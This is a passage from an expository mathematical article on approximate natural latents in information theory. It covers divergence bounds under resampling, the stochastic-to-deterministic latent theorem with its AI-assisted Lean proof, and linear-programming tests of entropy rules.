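(They redraw in the opposite order, which only swaps the names of the observables.) The right side is the sum of Λ's two redundancy errors, so applying both redundancy factorizations in turn moves us no further from P, measured from P, than that sum.

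The proof splits the left side in two. Q and R have the same distribution over the observables, and both make Λ depend on X1 alone. The logarithm of Q/R therefore involves only X1 and Λ, and P and Q agree about the joint distribution of those two variables. This gives

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R).

D(Q‖R) is the divergence between P and S after summing out X2, because P has the same marginal on (X1, Λ) as Q, and S has the same marginal on (X1, Λ) as R. Summing out a variable can't raise a divergence, so D(Q‖R) ≤ D(P‖S).

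The same argument covers any number of redraws, each of which adds at most one more redundancy error. But it doesn't prove the original claim. R is the product formed from the resampled distribution S according to X2 → X1 → Λ′, so the claim needs a bound on D(S‖R), whereas the inequality bounds D(P‖R), which averages over P instead of S.

In the last row of the fire-alarm table, D(P‖S) is 0.0020 bits and D(P‖R) is 0.0017 bits, yet D(S‖R) is 512 bits. The first two divergences are very small because P gives almost no weight to the outcomes on which S and R disagree.

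Wentworth and Lorell had hoped a similar inequality would hold for any two diagrams. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, but the version for the redundancy diagrams, or for one redundancy diagram and mediation, still looked right at that point.

A weaker version does hold in general. Suppose P satisfies one diagram to within ε₁ and another to within ε₂, both over the same n variables. Let Q be the product that the first diagram prescribes for P, and let R be the product that the second diagram prescribes for Q. Then

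D(P‖R) ≤ n · ε₁ + ε₂.

The proof uses the equation behind factorization transfer. D(P‖R) equals the second diagram's error plus the sum, over all variables, of the average divergence between P's and Q's conditionals. By the chain rule, each of these averages is at most D(P‖Q) = ε₁.

The factor n can't be replaced with a constant that works for diagrams of every size. Suppose two switches are each on 1% of the time but almost never together. There are also 100,000 fair coins, which all land heads if both switches are on and are independent otherwise. The first diagram leaves out the arrow between the switches, and the second leaves out all the arrows into the coins. If the switches are treated as independent, both are on with probability 0.0001, which gives every coin a tiny bias towards heads. In the second diagram, that bias adds to D(P‖R) once for each coin, so D(P‖R) is about six times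 ε₁ + ε₂. With more coins, the ratio would be larger.

### Measuring errors with Jensen–Shannon divergence

About two weeks after the counterexample, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the resampling claim by changing the error measure. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

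JS(U‖V) = ½ · D(U‖M) + ½ · D(V‖M).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a sample from U or V. JS(U‖V) is the information the sample gives about the coin toss, so it is never more than 1 bit. It is symmetric in U and V, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality.

Define a diagram's JS error as the JS divergence from P to the same product as before. Let e₁ and e₂ be Λ's JS errors for X1 → X2 → Λ and X2 → X1 → Λ, and let e_med be its JS error for mediation. If we redraw Λ from X2, the new errors are

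- zero for X1 → X2 → Λ′,
- at most (2√e₁ + √e₂)² for X2 → X1 → Λ′, and
- at most (2√e₁ + √e_med)² for mediation.

Each is at most 5 · (e₁ + e₂ + e_med), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This bound is linear and, unlike the August claim, also covers mediation.

We can prove it with the distributions from the chaining inequality. The new redundancy error is JS(S‖R), and the path S, P, Q, R connects its two ends. Measured by the square root of JS, the first leg has length √e₁ and the second has length √e₂. The last leg is at most √e₁, because, as before, comparing Q with R is the same as comparing P with S after summing out X2. (Anyone checking the post's own proof should note that its second lemma names R where it needs S.)

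For mediation, the path goes from S to P, then to P's mediation product, then to S's mediation product. The last step is again at most √e₁, because the two products differ only in the joint distribution of X1 and the latent. Lorell also searched numerically for violations with three binary variables and found none.

The KL divergence along the first leg of such a path can be small in one direction and enormous in the other. A commenter on Lorell's post suggested that this caused the original failure. An outcome can be rare under P but common under the resampled distribution, in which case it has little effect on the premises but a large effect on the conclusion.

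JS divergence also repairs the transfer from an approximate model. For the mediation and redundancy diagrams, if P and Q are again two models of the same variables,

√(JS error under P) ≤ √(JS error under Q) + 4 · √JS(P‖Q).

The path goes from P to Q, then to Q's product, and then to P's product. The distance from Q's product to P's product is at most 3 · √JS(P‖Q), because each product combines the joint distribution of two variables with one conditional distribution. In the tiny-mixtures example, the JS divergence between the two models is close to its maximum of 1 bit, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

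But JS divergence doesn't reflect how large an error is. In the example with the rare million-bit strings, switching to JS reduces P's error from 1,024 bits to about 0.0015. In the last row of the fire-alarm table, it reduces the redundancy error of Λ′ from 512 bits to about 0.0005. A small JS error guarantees that samples from the two distributions are hard to tell apart, but encoding data with the wrong distribution may still take many extra bits.

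We can convert a bound on KL error into a bound on JS error, but not the reverse. JS divergence is at most half of KL divergence, so if we start with a latent whose KL errors are small, the JS errors after resampling are at most 2.5 times the sum of those KL errors. The bounds for the Frankenstein and stitching rules use the fact that a KL error is a sum of conditional mutual informations, with one term per variable. A JS error isn't such a sum, so a proof that continues in JS needs new versions of both bounds.

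Wentworth and Lorell also considered keeping KL divergence but summing out the latent before comparing distributions, so that only predictions about the observables count. Every latent would then have a redundancy error of zero, because summing Λ out of P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X1) always gives back P(X1,X2).

Lorell was unsure whether to switch everything to JS and wanted a better justification for the choice of error measure. One commenter argued that the asymmetry of KL divergence is deliberate, because it measures the inefficiency of modelling a true distribution with a false one. That commenter took no position on whether Lorell's theorem should use KL, but another replied that KL suits natural latents, since minds should prefer models that compress and predict their environment efficiently. But resampling changes which distribution is treated as true, so the errors in the premises are measured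 on data from P and the error in the conclusion on data from S.

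## From a stochastic to a deterministic natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the resampling lemma for a larger theorem, that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. To state it precisely, call

I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

the *stochastic total* of Λ, and call

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

the *deterministic total* of Γ. The theorem is that there is a fixed constant C such that, for any two observables and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables has a deterministic total of at most C times the stochastic total of Λ.

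A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an example. In a cold room, your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. If both happen below roughly the same temperature, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, but once you have seen one, the other adds very little information about it. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is below that threshold.

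### What the theorem would provide

Deterministic latents are easier to use because they are nearly unique, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows. If Γ and Γ′ are two of them, we can apply the deterministic mediator theorem in both directions and add the results:

H(Γ|Γ′) + H(Γ′|Γ) ≤ deterministic total of Γ + deterministic total of Γ′.

Stochastic latents have no such guarantee, which affected the work on translation. In an earlier draft, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that the first modeller's latent is a "stochastic function" of the second's, meaning that it adds no information about the observables. In the version published in September 2025, they show that it is an ordinary function, but they assume from the start that the first modeller's latent is deterministic. The theorems therefore hold whether or not the conjecture is true, though the conjecture affects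 how often they apply.

Stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. Their three errors are symmetric in Λ, X1 and X2, so it is enough to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

The theorem also describes the original latent. Suppose Λ has stochastic total E and Γ has a deterministic total of at most C · E. Then Γ is nearly redundant and Λ nearly mediates, so H(Γ|Λ) is at most (C + 1) · E by the deterministic mediator theorem. Γ also nearly mediates, and Λ is nearly redundant. The blanket error is zero because Γ is a function of the observables, so I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) is also at most (C + 1) · E. So every good stochastic natural latent consists of Γ plus something that carries almost no further information about the observables.

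### The exact case

If both redundancy errors are zero, we can use the common part of the observables, the block label G from the section on the intersection property. Given G, Λ is independent of the observables. Since G is a function of each observable, the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(G|Λ) + I(X1;X2|G).

G therefore mediates at least as well as Λ, and its redundancy errors are zero. So the theorem holds with C = 1 whenever redundancy is exact, even if mediation is not.

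This argument has no approximate version because a little noise makes the common part disappear. In the noisy copies, B can replace the common part, with a deterministic total of 0.1403 bits compared with a stochastic total of 0.1190 bits for A. The conjecture was that a similar replacement always works.

### The August 2025 proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that bounds each deterministic error by about 2ε or 3ε when every stochastic error is at most ε. The bound had to hold for both large and small ε, and they doubted they would want one that didn't go to zero as ε does. Four months later they published their own proof, with a bound of 9ε. It assumes that every combination of values has positive probability and has three steps.

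**Resample.** Draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X2), as in the previous section, so that X1 → X2 → Λ′ holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell noticed that the resampling lemma would bound the mediation error as well as the other redundancy error. The new distribution is

P(X2) · P(X1|X2) · P(Λ|X2),

which treats X1 and Λ alike, so redrawing X1 from X2 instead would give the same result. And mediation is just a redundancy condition in which X1 plays the part of the latent and the observables are X2 and Λ.

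**Minimize.** Among the latents that are at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors, choose one on which no error can fall without another rising. The proof assumes that this latent minimizes

a · I(X1;X2|Λ) + b · I(Λ;X1|X2) + c · I(Λ;X2|X1)

for some positive weights a, b and c. Suppose two of its values, λ and λ′, can both occur with the same x1 and x2. At a minimum, moving a little probability from one to the other can't change the sum to first order. Since X1 → X2 → Λ holds exactly, this condition simplifies to

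(a + c) · log[ P(x1|λ) / P(x1|λ′) ] = c · log[ P(x2|λ) / P(x2|λ′) ].

The right side of the equation doesn't depend on x1. Because every combination of values is possible, the equation holds for every x1, so the ratio on the left is the same for every x1. The distributions of X1 given λ and given λ′ both sum to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the two distributions are identical. Merging λ and λ′ leaves the mediation error unchanged and can't raise either redundancy error. After all such merges, each value of X2 occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2.

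The counterexamples from October 2025 refute the first step. The second step has a separate gap, so repairing the resampling lemma would not have fixed the proof. The algebra in the third step is correct.

Let X1 and X2 be the noisy copies B and C, and let Λ′ equal C with probability ½ and be blank otherwise. Then X1 → X2 → Λ′ holds exactly. The mediation error is half of I(B;C), or 0.4299 bits, and the remaining redundancy error is half of H(C|B), or 0.0702 bits. If the last two steps were right, some function of C would do at least as well on both errors. But C is a single bit, so its only functions, up to relabelling, are a constant and C itself. The constant has a larger mediation error, 0.8597 bits, and C has a larger redundancy error, 0.1403 bits. Adding a tiny amount of noise to Λ′ makes every combination of values possible without changing this result.

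The mistake is the assumption about positive weights. If we slightly violate a condition that holds exactly, its error grows only with the square of the change, while the other two errors can fall in direct proportion to the change. A slight violation of X1 → X2 → Λ can therefore reduce the weighted sum of the errors, however large b is. The best latent that satisfies the condition exactly may correspond to a = c = 0, in which case the equation above becomes 0 = 0.

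Wentworth and Lorell had seen a hint of this. When asked how they found the argument, one of them said that latents they optimized numerically often lacked the structure the proof relies on. They thought resampling first would fix that problem.

### Copies and constants

Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof came out just before they started, so they worked through it to improve its bound instead. After finding the flaw, they returned to the conjecture. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), written under the names Alfred and Jeremy, they reported several partial results but could neither prove nor refute the conjecture.

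Three deterministic latents are available for any pair of observables. As with the noisy copies, the only error of a constant is its mediation error, I(X1;X2), and the only error of a copy of X1 is H(X1|X2). A copy of X2 leaves only H(X2|X1). The best of the three has a deterministic total of

min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ].

Copies have small errors when the observables are strongly correlated, and the constant has small errors when they are nearly independent, so the hard cases are in between. Any function Γ of the two observables satisfies H(Γ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1), because once X1 is known, Γ depends only on X2.

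For two fair bits that differ with probability q, no other function does better than this minimum. Let h(q) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, and arrange the four possible pairs of bits in a 2 × 2 table. Whenever Γ takes different values in the two cells of a row or column, it adds h(q)/2 to one of the redundancy errors. The rows and columns connect the four cells in a cycle, so a Γ that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the cycle. Its redundancy errors therefore add up to at least h(q).

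The ratio of about 1.82 mentioned earlier is the largest Gillen and Harwood found by numerically optimizing latents for this family. It occurs near q = 11%, where the constant and the copies are equally good. The best stochastic latent they found there equals the two bits' shared value about 95% of the time when the bits agree, and is a fair coin flip when they differ.

| Latent, with q = 11% | Mediation | Given X1 | Given X2 | Total (bits) |
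|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (deterministic errors) | 0.5001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5001 |
| Copy of X1 (deterministic errors) | 0 | 0 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| Whether both bits are 1 (deterministic errors) | 0.0087 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.5087 |
| Noisy report (stochastic errors) | 0.0700 | 0.1025 | 0.1025 | 0.2750 |

No function of the bits has a total below 0.4999, which is about 1.82 times 0.2750, so this distribution proves that C must be at least 1.81.

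The noisy-report example also shows that the bounty set a demanding target. If the report's error rate is 6% instead of 5%, all three of its stochastic errors are below 0.094 bits. But a constant has an error of 0.5 bits, and any other function has at least one redundancy error of about 0.25 bits. So if we measure latents by their largest error, as in the bounty, the factor must be at least about 2.6. This rules out a bound of 2ε, and 3ε would be close to the limit for this distribution alone.

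Searches over observables with three values each took tens of hours and gave ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few where the optimizer got stuck. Alfred and Jeremy took these results, the exact case, and signs that the conjecture held under Jensen–Shannon divergence as moderately strong evidence for it.

### When a constant is the best latent of any kind

For weakly correlated bits, the numerical search found that the best stochastic latent was also a constant. Gillen and Harwood confirmed by calculus that no small change to the constant could improve it, which leaves open whether some very different latent does better. A standard inequality rules that out. By the chain rule, the stochastic total of any Λ equals

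I(X1;X2) + 3 · I(Λ;X1,X2) − 2 · I(Λ;X1) − 2 · I(Λ;X2).

The first term is the total for a constant. So a constant is at least as good as Λ exactly when

I(Λ;X1) + I(Λ;X2) ≤ 3/2 · I(Λ;X1,X2).

Two fair bits that differ with probability q have correlation 1 − 2q. If this is at most ½, the two-function hypercontractive inequality (a strengthening of Hölder's inequality for correlated bits) states that, for any non-negative functions f and g,

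E[ f(X1) · g(X2) ] ≤ E[ f(X1)^(3/2) ]^(2/3) · E[ g(X2)^(3/2) ]^(2/3).

Let Q be the distribution of the two bits given one value of Λ. Set f to (Q(x1)/P(x1))^(2/3) and g to (Q(x2)/P(x2))^(2/3), which makes the right side equal to 1. The product P · f · g then has a total probability of at most 1, so the average of log[Q/(P · f · g)] over Q can't be negative. This gives

D( Q(X1,X2) ‖ P(X1,X2) ) ≥ 2/3 · [ D( Q(X1) ‖ P(X1) ) + D( Q(X2) ‖ P(X2) ) ].

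Averaging over the values of Λ gives the inequality we need, so when q is between ¼ and ½, a constant has the smallest total of any latent, stochastic or deterministic, and the ratio is 1. When q is below ¼, a latent very weakly correlated with the bits' shared value has a smaller total than a constant.

### Why the three simple latents are not enough

Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that every stochastic total is at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)], which would prove the conjecture with either a copy of an observable or a constant as Γ. A commenter pointed out that this can't work for larger observables. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k fair bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three quantities are k bits, but the shared half of the string is an exact natural latent with a total of zero. So in general, Γ has to keep part of an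 observable and discard the rest.

They also tried writing a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of its components' errors. The conjecture needs a lower bound on the mixture's error, but their reversed inequality includes a factor that grows without limit as one component's probability approaches zero.

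There may be no function Γ of the pair that carries exactly as much information as Λ about each observable and about the pair. If there were, replacing Λ with Γ would leave the mediation error unchanged, because that error depends only on those three quantities. H(Γ|X1) would also equal I(Λ;X2|X1), and likewise with X1 and X2 swapped. The noisy report in the table is a case where no such function exists. It carries 0.6351 bits of information about the pair of bits. The information a function of the pair carries about the pair equals the function's entropy, which can take only a few values, none of them 0.6351 bits.

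### The machine-checked proof of 2026

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to a new proof, which Lorell announced on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The new theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. For every such pair there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

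deterministic total of Γ ≤ 1771 · (stochastic total of Λ).

The statement no longer requires every combination of values to be possible. Γ also comes before Λ in the statement, so a single function has to work for every latent. This order strengthens the statement less than it may seem to. Up to relabelling, there are only finitely many functions of the observables, so one of them has the smallest deterministic total, and we can always use that one.

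Putting Γ first suggests a way to avoid resampling. We can look for a single lower bound on the stochastic totals of all latents, as in the calculation for weakly correlated bits, instead of transforming a given Λ step by step and tracking how its errors grow. Lorell has not published a readable version of the proof, and he said he didn't plan to describe where 1771 comes from. A reader had the AI model Claude Opus 5 examine a later version with a smaller constant. According to the model's summary, that version relies on Hölder's inequality for two functions and on maximal correlation, the largest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. For two fair bits, maximal correlation is the same 1 − 2q as above.

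With a proof that nobody has read through, the main risk is that the formal statement means something other than what its author intended. Several people checked for this:

- Lorell had AI models look for exploits and compare the formal statement with the theorem.
- Another reader read the top-level statement and the definitions it uses, and thought they were correct.
- A third person had written a formal version of the conjecture before the announcement, without using AI. They connected Lorell's files to it with a small amount of extra code.

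The third check is the strongest. The same person also ran the result through Lean's Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Claude's check of the later version found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved steps.

Contributors quickly submitted versions with lower constants, first 698 and then 96. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. In his tests 1.838 kept appearing, but another contributor has since posted a Lean proof that C is at least 1.948. The same person, mostly using GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It covers both the condition that each observable alone determines the latent and the weaker condition that the observables still determine it when any one is left out.

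A constant of 96 is still too large for most numerical purposes. For the noisy copies, it guarantees a deterministic total of at most 11.4 bits, while B achieves 0.1403. The guarantee becomes useful as the errors shrink, which doesn't happen with the intersection property. If the flip rate is 0.0001% instead of 1%, the stochastic total of A is 0.0000388 bits and the guarantee is 0.0037 bits, while a copy achieves 0.0000407.

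Two batches of n coin flips are a harder case. When Λ is the bias, the stochastic total approaches 1 bit as n grows, so the guarantee is about 96 bits for large n. A constant latent has a deterministic total of roughly ½ log n bits, which is less than 96 bits unless each batch has at least about 2¹⁹² flips.

The theorem also doesn't give an efficient way to find Γ. There are 15 different functions to try for two observables with two values each, but more than 10 billion if each has four values. Lorell would like a proof that constructs Γ directly, and he hopes a proof with a constant close to the true one will explain why the theorem holds.

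### Bounding the errors separately

The theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, but some of the people working on it wanted a stronger result. One contributor hoped to require that Γ mediate at least as well as Λ, and then to bound Γ's redundancy errors by a multiple of Λ's. Another reader posted a counterexample produced by Claude Opus 5.

It uses the same kind of latent that broke the second step of the August proof. Let B and C be the noisy copies again, and let Λ equal B with probability t and be blank otherwise. Then:

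- The mediation error is (1 − t) · I(B;C), because B is known whenever Λ isn't blank.
- I(Λ;B|C) is t · H(B|C).
- I(Λ;C|B) is zero, because an independent coin decides whether to report B.

If t is 0.01, Λ has a mediation error of 0.8511 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.0014 bits. A constant Γ narrowly fails the requirement, with a mediation error of 0.8597 bits. By the argument about cycles, every other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.1403 bits in total, 100 times Λ's total. This ratio is 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks, so no fixed multiple is enough.

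The calculation is correct, and the comment also explains the cause. Unlike a function of the observables, a stochastic latent can switch randomly between a copy and a constant, which allows any compromise between their errors.

The comment left open a weaker version, which is also false, in which Γ's mediation error may be up to some fixed multiple of Λ's. In this example, the constant qualifies with a multiple of 2 whenever t is at most ½. A counterexample to every multiple raises the flip rate of the noisy copies from 1% to 45% and takes A as the latent. A has redundancy errors of 0.0072 bits each and a mediation error of zero, so Γ must also mediate exactly, whatever the multiple. A constant has a mediation error of 0.00007 bits, so it doesn't qualify. Any other function of B and C has redundancy errors of at least 0.9999 bits in total, about 70 times A's total, and this ratio grows without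 limit as the flip rate approaches 50%.

Letting Γ contain some randomness of its own weakens both counterexamples but doesn't remove them. This randomness is allowed because deterministic natural latents only have to be approximately determined by the observables. The ratios still grow without limit, but roughly as the logarithm of their earlier values. A Γ that takes a second value with small probability p adds about p · log(1/p) bits of entropy given either observable, and it can reduce the mediation error only in proportion to p.

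The comment also suggested giving the mediation error a weight w in both totals. For any single weight, the weighted bound follows from the theorem, with the theorem's constant C multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger, but no single value of that constant works for all weights. In the example with a flip rate of 45%, a weight of 20,000 raises the constant latent's total to 1.44 bits, while A's stays at 0.0143 because A mediates exactly. The best function of the variables B and C is then a copy of one of them, which is again about 70 times worse than A.

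This example is consistent with the unweighted theorem, since the constant's total of 0.00007 bits is far below A's. But a proof that uses the theorem has to allow for trading one error for another. If Λ mediates to within a millionth of a bit but is redundant only to within a hundredth, the theorem bounds Γ's mediation error only by about C hundredths of a bit. Any later step that needs the original precision would have to use Λ instead.

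## How to test a rule that has no proved bound

A new proof about latents may need a step that none of the rules so far covers. Suppose two people have latents M and N, each of which mediates between the observables X1 and X2, and suppose M and N are independent of each other. The proof might need to conclude that X1 and X2 are independent too. That seems plausible, because everything X1 and X2 share seems to pass through both M and N, which have nothing in common.

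Call this the *independent mediators rule*. Its premises have errors I(X1;X2|M), I(X1;X2|N) and I(M;N), and its conclusion has error I(X1;X2).

### Turning the question into a linear program

Every diagram error is a sum of conditional mutual informations, and each of those is a combination of four joint entropies:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z).

Four variables have 15 joint entropies, one for each non-empty subset, so every error is a linear function of the same 15 numbers.

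These numbers must satisfy the *Shannon inequalities*, which state that no conditional entropy or conditional mutual information is negative. They all follow from H(Xᵢ|all the others) ≥ 0 for each variable and I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|S) ≥ 0 for each pair of variables and each subset S of the rest, so a test needs only 28 inequalities for four variables and 11,530 for ten.

We fix the sum of the premise errors at 1 and maximize the conclusion's error. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. If the maximum is K, the conclusion's error is at most K times the sum of the premise errors for every distribution. The solver also returns a weight for each Shannon inequality, and adding up the weighted inequalities proves the bound. These weights are a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver.

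We used the *contraction rule* earlier to derive stitching from the Frankenstein rule. Its certificate is just the chain rule,

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z),

where the left side is the conclusion's error and the right side adds up the two premise errors, so K = 1.

Kenig and Suciu (2018) show in *Integrity Constraints Revisited* that a finite K exists whenever the exact rule follows from the Shannon inequalities. K may be larger than 1, and one of their examples needs K = 3. Their general upper limit for n variables is (2ⁿ)!, which is about 21 trillion for n = 4.

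For the independent mediators rule, the program has no maximum. In such cases the solver can produce a list of numbers that satisfies the Shannon inequalities and makes every premise error zero but leaves the conclusion's error positive. One such list assigns

- 2 bits to each variable,
- 4 bits to M and N together, and 3 bits to every other pair, and
- 4 bits to any three variables and to all four.

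With these numbers, I(X1;X2) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

### Searching for a counterexample

A list like this doesn't refute the rule, because there may be no distribution with those entropies. We have to look for an actual distribution.

The easiest distributions to test make some variables constant and all the others copies of one fair coin. Kenig and Suciu prove that these are the only distributions we need to test when each premise either involves every variable or says that some variables determine others. If such a rule passes on all of them, it holds exactly and has a linear bound with K at most n²/4. Mediation and redundancy diagrams over X1, X2 and Λ involve all three variables, so every rule that holds exactly and has only those premises has a linear bound. This adds to the classes covered earlier, which were rules with a single premise diagram and Kenig's rules with unconditional premises.

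The independent mediators rule passes this first test. A violation would require X1 and X2 to be copies of the coin. M and N would then also have to be copies in order to mediate, so they wouldn't be independent. However, Kenig and Suciu's theorem doesn't apply, because mediation by M doesn't involve N.

The two coins from the section on mediators are a counterexample to the rule. M and N are independent fair coins, X1 is 1 if both are 1, and X2 is 1 if at least one is. M mediates exactly, as shown there, and by symmetry so does N. But X2 is always 1 when X1 is, so X1 and X2 are dependent, and I(X1;X2) is 0.1226 bits.

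If we can't find a simple counterexample, we can numerically maximize the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' errors, starting with two or three values per variable. If the ratio keeps growing as the premise errors shrink, the rule probably has no linear bound. Rounding error could also cause this growth, so we can check by repeating the calculation with exact arithmetic.

Whether an exact rule holds is decidable if there is a limit on how many values each variable can take. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) explains that conditional independence can then be written as an arithmetic formula in the probabilities. But a rule that holds for binary variables might still fail for variables with more values.

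### Repairing the rule with a blanket premise

The theorem about mediators and redundant latents needed the premise that the two latents are independent given the observables. The error of that premise here is I(M;N|X1,X2). It is 1 bit for the list of numbers above, so the list no longer satisfies all the premises. If we add this premise, the program returns K = 1 with the following certificate:

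I(X1;X2|M) + I(X1;X2|N) + I(M;N) + I(M;N|X1,X2)
= I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|M,N) + I(M;N|X1) + I(M;N|X2).

To check it, expand both sides into entropies. Each side comes to

H(M,X1) + H(M,X2) + H(N,X1) + H(N,X2) − H(M,N) − H(X1,X2) − H(M,N,X1,X2).

The last three terms on the right side of the certificate can't be negative, so I(X1;X2) is at most the sum of the four premise errors. For the two coins, the left side is 0.5 bits, all from the blanket premise, and the right side is 0.1226 + 0 + 0.1887 + 0.1887 = 0.5 bits.

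K can't be smaller than 1. If M, X1 and X2 are copies of one fair coin and N is constant, the only premise error is I(X1;X2|N), which is 1 bit, and the conclusion's error is also 1 bit.

### Bounds that the Shannon inequalities miss

If we replace the blanket premise with the assumption that X1 and X2 have a stochastic natural latent Λ, the program again finds no maximum. Extending the list of numbers by treating Λ as a copy of M makes every premise error zero.

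Yet this rule does have a linear bound. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, quote an inequality that in the present notation is

I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(X1;X2|N) + I(M;N) + [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ].

The bracketed expression is the stochastic total of Λ. The inequality slightly generalizes one that Zhang and Yeung published in 1998, the first known entropy inequality that doesn't follow from Shannon's.

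We can prove it with the mediator theorem. First, redraw Λ from its distribution given X1 and X2. This changes none of the terms, because the terms that contain Λ involve only Λ and the observables. It also makes Λ independent of M and N together, given the observables. Therefore

I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(Λ;M) + I(Λ;X1,X2|M),

and by the mediator theorem the last term is at most I(X1;X2|M) plus Λ's two redundancy errors. The same holds for N. We also have

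I(Λ;M) + I(Λ;N) ≤ I(Λ;M,N) + I(M;N) ≤ I(Λ;X1,X2) + I(M;N).

If we add the bounds for M and N and cancel one I(Λ;X1,X2), we get

I(Λ;X1,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(X1;X2|N) + I(M;N) + 2 · (sum of Λ's redundancy errors).

Finally, I(X1;X2) equals I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1,X2) minus the two redundancy errors, which gives the inequality.

Every step except the redrawing is a Shannon inequality. The linear program fails because its constraints don't imply that we can redraw a variable. To fix this, we can add a redrawn copy as an extra variable, with the appropriate independence and the same entropies as the original wherever their distributions agree. According to Kaced and Romashchenko, most known proofs of non-Shannon inequalities use this kind of construction, so a failed program is worth running again with one or two redrawn variables. This won't always be enough, since Matúš proved that no finite list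 of linear inequalities implies all the others for four or more variables.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the stochastic total of any latent. For the two coins, the first three terms on the right are zero, so every latent for X1 and X2 has a stochastic total of at least 0.1226 bits. A constant latent has exactly this total, so it is the best latent for these observables.

### Exact rules with no linear bound

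We can take N itself as the natural latent. The inequality then counts I(X1;X2|N) twice, so the rule has K at most 2. Suppose we keep only one of N's redundancy diagrams, X1 → X2 → N, with error I(N;X1|X2). The rule still holds exactly:

1. X1 is independent of X2 given N, and of N given X2. By the double Markov property, X1 depends on N and X2 only through their common part, G.
2. M is independent of N and therefore of G.
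3. G is a function of X2, and M mediates between X1 and X2, so X1 is independent of G given M.
4. From steps 2 and 3, G is independent of X1 and M together. X1 is therefore independent of G, and by step 1 it is independent of X2.

The first step relies on a common part, which a little noise can remove, so we should suspect that the rule has no bound. Kaced and Romashchenko prove that it has none. Their counterexample is, up to relabelling, the same pair of coins with M biased towards 0, and its only nonzero premise error is I(N;X1|X2).

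| Chance that M is 1 | I(N;X1∣X2) (bits) | I(X1;X2) (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0790 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.000289 | 0.00978 | 34 |
| 0.2% | 0.00000289 | 0.000998 | 346 |

When M is 1 with small probability p, the premise's error is about 0.72p² and the conclusion's error is about p/2, so the conclusion's error is proportional to the square root of the premise's.

A square-root bound doesn't hold in general either. If we take 10,000 independent copies of the example in the last row and treat each of M, N, X1 and X2 as a list of 10,000 values, the errors add across the copies. The premise error is then 0.029 bits and the conclusion's error is about 10 bits. With a smaller p and more copies, the premise error can go to zero while the conclusion's error grows without limit.

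To get any bound, we have to include a quantity that isn't a premise error. For every positive whole number k, an inequality due to Matúš gives

I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(M;N) + (k+3)/2 · I(X1;X2|N) + (k+1)/2 · I(N;X1|X2) + (1/k) · I(N;X2|X1).

(Kenig and Suciu print (k−1)/2 in the fourth term. That can't be right, because setting k = 1 and swapping X1 and X2 would give a linear bound.) The last term is the redundancy error we dropped. A larger k makes it matter less but increases the weight on two of the premises. If δ is the sum of the premise errors, a good choice of k gives

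I(X1;X2) ≤ 2δ + √( 2δ · I(N;X2|X1) ).

For p = 2%, this is 0.024 bits, compared with a true value of 0.0098. The bound is useful only if we can also limit I(N;X2|X1), which can be as large as the entropy of X2.

Kenig and Suciu prove a general version. For every exact rule that also holds for limits of entropies, and for every ε > 0, there is a λ such that

conclusion's error ≤ λ · (sum of premise errors) + ε · H(all the variables).

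Not every exact rule holds for such limits. For example, Kaced and Romashchenko show that another of Zhang and Yeung's inequalities fails for them. This inequality implies that the exact independent mediators rule holds when M and N are also independent given X1 alone. With this extra condition, the rule still has no linear bound.

The original list of numbers also satisfies the premises of this version and of the version with a single redundancy diagram. So the linear program returns the same result for a false rule, for exact rules with no bound, and for a rule with K at most 2.

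### Whether all the rules can be classified

In the discussion of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Vanessa Kosoy asked about a full classification of the rules, and a commenter called Lorxus replied that there probably isn't one.

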